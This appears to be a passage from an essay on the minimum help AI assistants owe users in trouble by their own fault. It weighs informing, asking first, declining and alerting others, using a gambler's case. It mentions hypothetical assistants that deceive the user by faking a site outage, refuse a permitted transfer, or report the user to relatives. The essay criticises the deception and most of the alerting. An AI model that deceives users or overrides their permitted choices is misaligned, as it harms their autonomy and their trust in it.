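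Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) studied language models' attitudes towards people, not the advice the models give. They showed the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The models expressed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards people with depression. Many people blame drinkers for their condition, but few would blame anyone for schizophrenia, so the stigma probably did not depend on fault.

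None of these studies varied the cause of someone's trouble while keeping the need the same. A direct test would send an assistant pairs of messages, such as one from a man who cannot pay his rent because he gambled and one from a man who cannot pay because his employer went bankrupt. If the second man received a fuller list of places to get help, the assistant would be basing its help on fault, a condition that neither developer's published minimums include.

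### Benefit and assistance in terms of capabilities

Telling Ben where to find a debt adviser and placing his bet both help him in some sense. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), which draws on Sen and Nussbaum, the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari offer a way to distinguish the two. On their account, an AI system confers a meaningful benefit when it increases people's ability to pursue their life plans and wellbeing while upholding their basic rights. They treat this as an ideal that goes beyond moral permissibility. They also list ways in which a system can fail people, including unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

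An assistant that places Ben's bet does what he asks. On this account, whether that benefits him depends on how the bet affects his other plans, and if he loses, he will have very little left to pursue them. An assistant that pretends the site is down to stop him betting protects his savings but deceives him. On this account, then, some ways of protecting people are wrong even if they lead to better outcomes. It is less clear whether openly refusing to place the bet would be unjustified paternalism, since that depends on what justifies paternalism.

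Applying the account also requires deciding which capabilities are basic. Nussbaum offers a list, but Sen declined to fix one and thought each society should decide through public discussion. A developer whose assistant works in a hundred countries cannot wait for each of them to do that. If the developer adopts one list for everyone, a company decides what people are entitled to. If it follows each country's threshold, as Nussbaum's view suggests, the minimum help Ben is owed changes when he travels to a country with a different threshold.

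Anthropic's emergency rule mostly avoids this problem because it protects human life, which almost any list would include. A developer that wanted the rule to cover housing or debt would have to defend a more controversial list.

### Four floors an assistant could have

An assistant's floor is the least it does for any user, however the user got into trouble. Four candidates, from least to most intrusive, are giving information, asking before an irreversible step, declining to help with the step, and alerting someone else. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people send Ben's request and 50 of them would regret the bet by the next morning.

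| Floor | Effect on the 50 | Effect on the 950 | What Ben can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Those who misjudged the odds may stop | They read a few lines they already knew | Have the assistant place the bet |
| Asking first | Those acting on impulse may stop | They answer one question | Confirm, and have the assistant place the bet |
| Declining | Some will not bother to do it themselves | They do it themselves or switch assistants | Place the bet himself |
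| Alerting someone | A relative may step in, perhaps too late | A relative learns something private | Place the bet, unless the relative dissuades him |

**Giving information.** The assistant could tell Ben that the bet pays 1.9 times the stake on a roughly even chance. For his 6,000, he would get back either 11,400 or nothing, an average of about 5,700, and about half the time he would have no rent money. Telling him this is little trouble for anyone. But Ben has been informed and competent throughout, so he already knows it and bets anyway. This minimum helps people who are mistaken about their options, so it does not help Ben.

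Asking each of the thousand users one question first would take them less than three hours in total, at ten seconds each. If a fifth of the 50 then stopped, ten people would keep their savings.

Asking a single question is least adequate when Ben has already asked for more protection. Suppose he told the assistant last month never to let him bet. Under the rule in OpenAI's dessert example, the assistant would ask him one question and then let him bet. British gamblers can bind themselves more firmly through GAMSTOP, a free scheme that blocks people who register from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and doesn't let them cancel early. An assistant could likewise honour Ben's earlier instruction, or at least delay the transfer for a day. This restriction would be easier to defend than one imposed by a developer because Ben set it himself, though he may disagree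 when he wants to bet on the match.

The assistant could decline to make the transfer, tell Ben so, and keep helping him with everything else. It need not stop him from opening the site himself, so refusing protects him mainly by making the bet less convenient. If he gives up, 6,000 and a year's rent are safe. If he switches to a less careful assistant, or to an unlicensed site that it recommends, he may end up worse off than if the first assistant had placed the bet. Refusing is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's and OpenAI's position that such decisions belong to the user, unless one distinguishes respecting a decision from carrying it out. A friend can make the same distinction by accepting that Ben will bet but not lending him the money.

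**Alerting someone.** This floor would have the assistant write to Ben's sister or his bank. It fits his bet badly, because neither can usually stop a competent adult from spending his own money, and he loses his privacy whether or not they do. It would also break rules that OpenAI has set for ordinary tasks. In one example described by Clubic, ChatGPT should write the invitation to a birthday party for a user's friend Leo without mentioning that he has recently stopped drinking. In another, ChatGPT books a business trip within an agreed budget and deadline and may not exceed those limits even if doing so would serve the user. By the same reasoning, an assistant could hardly write to Ben's sister for his own good.

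The case for alerting others is stronger when someone may die and cannot act for himself. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but was exploring ways for people to name an emergency contact. If a user has named a contact in advance, an assistant that alerts that person is following the user's own instruction.

For gambling, asking first seems the best default before the bet, with a firmer block for users who have requested one. Declining might be justified when there are strong signs of addiction, because an assistant can then doubt whether the decision is really Ben's. But the harshness objection is mostly about what happens after he has lost. Information, which does little for him before the bet, then helps a good deal, because he may not know that he can ask the council for help even if he is at fault, or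 where to see a doctor without paying.

The assistant can help Ben unconditionally, but it cannot replace the council's help, which comes with conditions. If a housing form asks how he lost his home, the assistant can help him write a clear answer, but it may not invent an excuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, according to Clubic, an airline waives a fee only for bereaved passengers, and ChatGPT may not make up a death in the family to get the money back.

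### Does a floor require watching people?

An assistant can respond only to need it detects, and detecting it may require analysing everything Ben types. Anderson objected to officials who pry into people's pasts, and software that scans every conversation for signs of ruin could be more intrusive than any of them. Anthropic includes freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh.

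How serious this is depends on what minimum help is required. A rule about actions needs little personal information, since the assistant can ask before any transfer that empties an account, whoever owns it and whatever the money is for. Ana would get the same question when paying the deposit on a house. The emergency rule relies on what a user has chosen to write. Alerting needs much more personal information, because the assistant must judge the user's condition as well as his request.

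Errors also do more harm under some floors than others. Imagine 100,000 users, of whom 500 are in serious danger from gambling. A detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It flags 450 people correctly and 1,990 by mistake, so more than four in five flags are wrong. If each flag leads to a question, 1,990 people are briefly annoyed, but if it leads to a message to a relative, 1,990 families receive a false and embarrassing report.

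Clubic quotes OpenAI as writing that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. An assistant that remembers Ben's losses and treats him more cautiously gives him reason to wonder. It could reduce this problem by telling him what it has taken into account and letting him correct it. That would also give him a chance to prove a prediction about him wrong, and Heitzig and Potham's objective did not guarantee him that chance.

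### Why should a product owe Ben anything?

Anderson's duty to secure people's standing as equals holds between citizens, who fulfill it largely through the state. A company that sells software has not promised to do this, and a tool has no duty to help its owner. The claim that AI assistants owe a minimum of help to users who choose badly therefore needs another argument.

One argument is that an assistant that moves Ben's money and places his bet carries out the act, unlike a tool or a bystander, and that taking part in someone's ruin needs more justification than failing to prevent it. This supports asking Ben first and perhaps declining. It does not support alerting anyone, and it weakens once Ben has consented, as Anthropic's example of the financial adviser illustrates.

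A modest duty of rescue is enough to justify help in an emergency. Most people think that a passer-by who sees a man collapse should call an ambulance if he can do so without any sacrifice, whether or not the man was drunk. With an AI assistant, the duty falls on the company, which decides in advance how the assistant will respond. By this argument, Ben should get a phone number and safety information, but the company would not have to find him a flat.

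Citizens could also carry out their own duty through companies. English law already forbids bar staff to sell alcohol to someone who is drunk, without treating the pub as the customer's guardian. Parliament could similarly require assistants to provide emergency information and to ask before emptying an account. Ana would pay for these two requirements through her subscription, as customers do with any safety rule, but the cost would be small. A legal duty to detect and report gambling problems would cost more and revive the objection about surveillance.

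At present the minimums are company policy. Anthropic writes that its constitution "is likely to change in important ways in the future", and Business Today reports that Claude is unavailable to people in some regions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now lets users override its principle on controlling side effects. If a developer dropped its emergency rule next year, Ben would have no more grounds for complaint than if his town closed a clinic it had run as a kindness, unless a law or a promise obliged the developer to keep the rule.
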